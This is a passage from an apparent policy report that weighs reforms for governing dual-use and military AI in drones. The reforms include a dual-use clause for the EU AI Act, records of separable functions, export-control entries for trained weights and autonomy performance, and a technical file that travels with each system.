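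South Korea may test having separate laws for civilian and defence AI. In January 2026, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed an act on defence AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). The act would provide a national strategy and a legal framework for the systems that the civilian act excludes. EU member states could do the same, since national parliaments face no treaty limit, but a supplier that sells across Europe would then face up to 27 sets of rules.

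### An explicit dual-use clause

The simplest reform would move the AI Act's rule on dual-use systems from Recital 24 into Article 2. A clause could read: "A provider that offers a system for any purpose outside the exclusion shall comply with this Regulation for every copy of that system. Use of a copy exclusively for excluded purposes remains outside this Regulation."

This would add few systems to those the recital already covers, and its main benefit would be certainty. In Case B, the manufacturer could no longer argue that the ministry's units were a separate, purely military supply. The ministry could still use them freely, and the manufacturer would have to tell the ministry about any defect that affects every copy.

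The clause would also need to define when two versions count as one system, which matters more in practice. Comparing functions, training data and measured behaviour would be a better test than requiring identical code, which a developer could too easily avoid by retraining a tracker for a few minutes to change its weights. Two versions would count as one system if a civilian customer could replace one with the other and notice no relevant difference.

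The clause would add almost no burden for civilian makers, since they already have to comply. It would not affect most of Ukraine's suppliers, because the AI Act does not cover their exports, but a company that delivers modules to a drone factory in Germany would need to keep its military version genuinely distinct from its civilian one. A regulator could check the clause by comparing documents and running both versions on the same test videos.

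### A record of separable functions

A stronger proposal would require manufacturers to keep a list of every function that a customer can switch on, replace or remove. For the module in Case C, the list might include visual navigation, object tracking, camera pointing and distance keeping. Each entry would give the function's software version, the categories of training data, the customer need it meets and how to activate it. If a later version could also steer the drone into the tracked object, the manufacturer would have to add that function to the list.

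Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers draw up a related document, a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program and which market surveillance authorities can request. The list can show that a product contains a certain vision library or a file of weights, but not whether the weights are for recognising insulators or tanks, so the record of functions would have to add that.

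The record would reveal military functions that the manufacturer ships switched off and new model weights that change what an existing product does, both of which a brochure can hide. It would also give honest companies the development records they need to prove a civilian purpose.

The extra work should be modest for a company with orderly release notes, but it would be a noticeable burden for a small firm that adapts its module for each customer. A supplier to Ukraine may send new weights every few days, so a workable rule would let it deliver an urgent update first and complete the record within, say, a month. The record should also stay confidential, because an enemy who learned the conditions in which a tracker fails would know how to hide a vehicle from it.

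A regulator could verify most of the record by installing the software and trying the functions, but it could not prove that a neural network has no undocumented ability. The proposal would also work poorly for a general-purpose model, which has no separable parts to list.

### Control entries for trained models

Because trained weights fit awkwardly into the existing export categories, a new entry could name them explicitly. The drafter would then need a threshold.

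Computing power is the obvious candidate because engineers can calculate it, but it would miss drones entirely. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and four months later it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Compare a small detector that needs 10 billion operations to process one image. Training costs about three times as much per image, so 100 passes over 3,200 photographs take

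10¹⁰ × 3 × 100 × 3,200 ≈ 10¹⁶ operations.

That is ten billion times less than the American threshold, and the calculation is the same for photographs of insulators and photographs of tanks.

An entry could instead cover weights trained or fine-tuned to recognise military equipment. It would cover the armoured-vehicle recognition model that the manufacturer in Case C sends after shipping the module, without a debate about whether weights are software or technology. The entry would rarely affect inspection companies, but organisations that map wrecked tanks would need an exemption or a licence.

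Suppliers to Ukraine would bear most of the burden, because licensing each set of weights could take longer than the weights stay useful. A general licence for approved Ukrainian recipients, with reports afterwards, would reduce the delay because the licensing authority would check each recipient once instead of checking every update.

Officials could check part of this by showing the detector pictures of tanks, lorries and tractors and seeing which it separates. They would need such a test because they cannot read the training data from the weights, and a manufacturer can rename the category "tank" as "type 7". The entry would still miss models trained on civilian targets, like the propane-tank detector that Ukrainian officials describe in the Zaporizhzhia drone. It would also exclude published weights if it kept the usual exception for public software.

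### Control entries for autonomy performance

Another option is to control systems based on how well they fly, track or complete tasks without help. China's rule for unmanned land platforms, which sets a 95% threshold for tasks in unknown environments, is a precedent. Such a rule would cover a capable module even if its maker never mentioned a military purpose.

Measuring such a threshold takes many trials. If a system truly succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without failure is 0.95ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%, a tester who sees no failures needs

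0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

or 59 successful flights in a row. Separate results for clear weather, fog, forest and town would take 236. Near a threshold the answer stays uncertain even then. A tracker that keeps its target in 80 of 100 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

A manufacturer may also want its drone to fail an export test, unlike a safety test, and can easily make it fail by choosing poor settings. Officials would therefore have to run the test themselves, using the best settings available to any customer and a standard course with fixed targets, obstacles and jamming.

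This proposal would burden civilian makers the most. A tracker that never loses track of an insulator is safer beside a live power line but also more likely to need a licence, so the rule would penalise the improvement that aviation regulators want. Ukraine's suppliers would need licences for the modules that work under jamming. The threshold would also become outdated quickly, as the old autonomy test in the main drone entry did.

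An entry for a narrow military task would do less damage. It could cover software that holds a collision course towards a moving vehicle after the radio link fails. Testers can observe that behaviour, and few inspection drones need it. Much of this software is already on the military list, so the entry would mainly help with products whose makers deny designing them for military use.

### A technical file that travels with the system

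The last proposal addresses the missing evidence in Case D. Each system would have a technical file that is passed on with it from owner to owner. The file would describe the training data, operating limits, test results and known failures, and anyone who later modified the system would record their changes in it.

A travelling file would help a police force find out, before the first flight, that a tracker has only ever followed armoured vehicles. It would also help an army that buys a commercial module and needs more than the manufacturer's figures for insulators. It would not, however, catch prohibited sales.

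To show which software the file describes, the manufacturer could include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the program and its weights. If anyone changes even a single weight, the code no longer matches, and the new owner knows that the old test results may not apply. A regulator can check the hash in minutes, but checking whether the test results were reported honestly takes much longer and may require repeating some tests.

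Civilian providers of high-risk systems will have to write most of this documentation anyway. For purely military suppliers, the file would be a new cost. It could also be dangerous for Ukraine's suppliers, because a captured file would reveal the conditions in which a drone fails. The drone should therefore carry only the hash and a reference number. The manufacturer or a national authority could keep the sensitive part and release it to an approved new owner.

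The EU could not easily use the AI Act to require the file for purely military systems, but it could make the file a condition of funding. Torregrosa Basco suggests attaching conditions to EU defence funding to limit harmful systems, and the European Defence Fund could require documentation in the same way. Member states could require the file in their own procurement contracts without waiting for new EU law.
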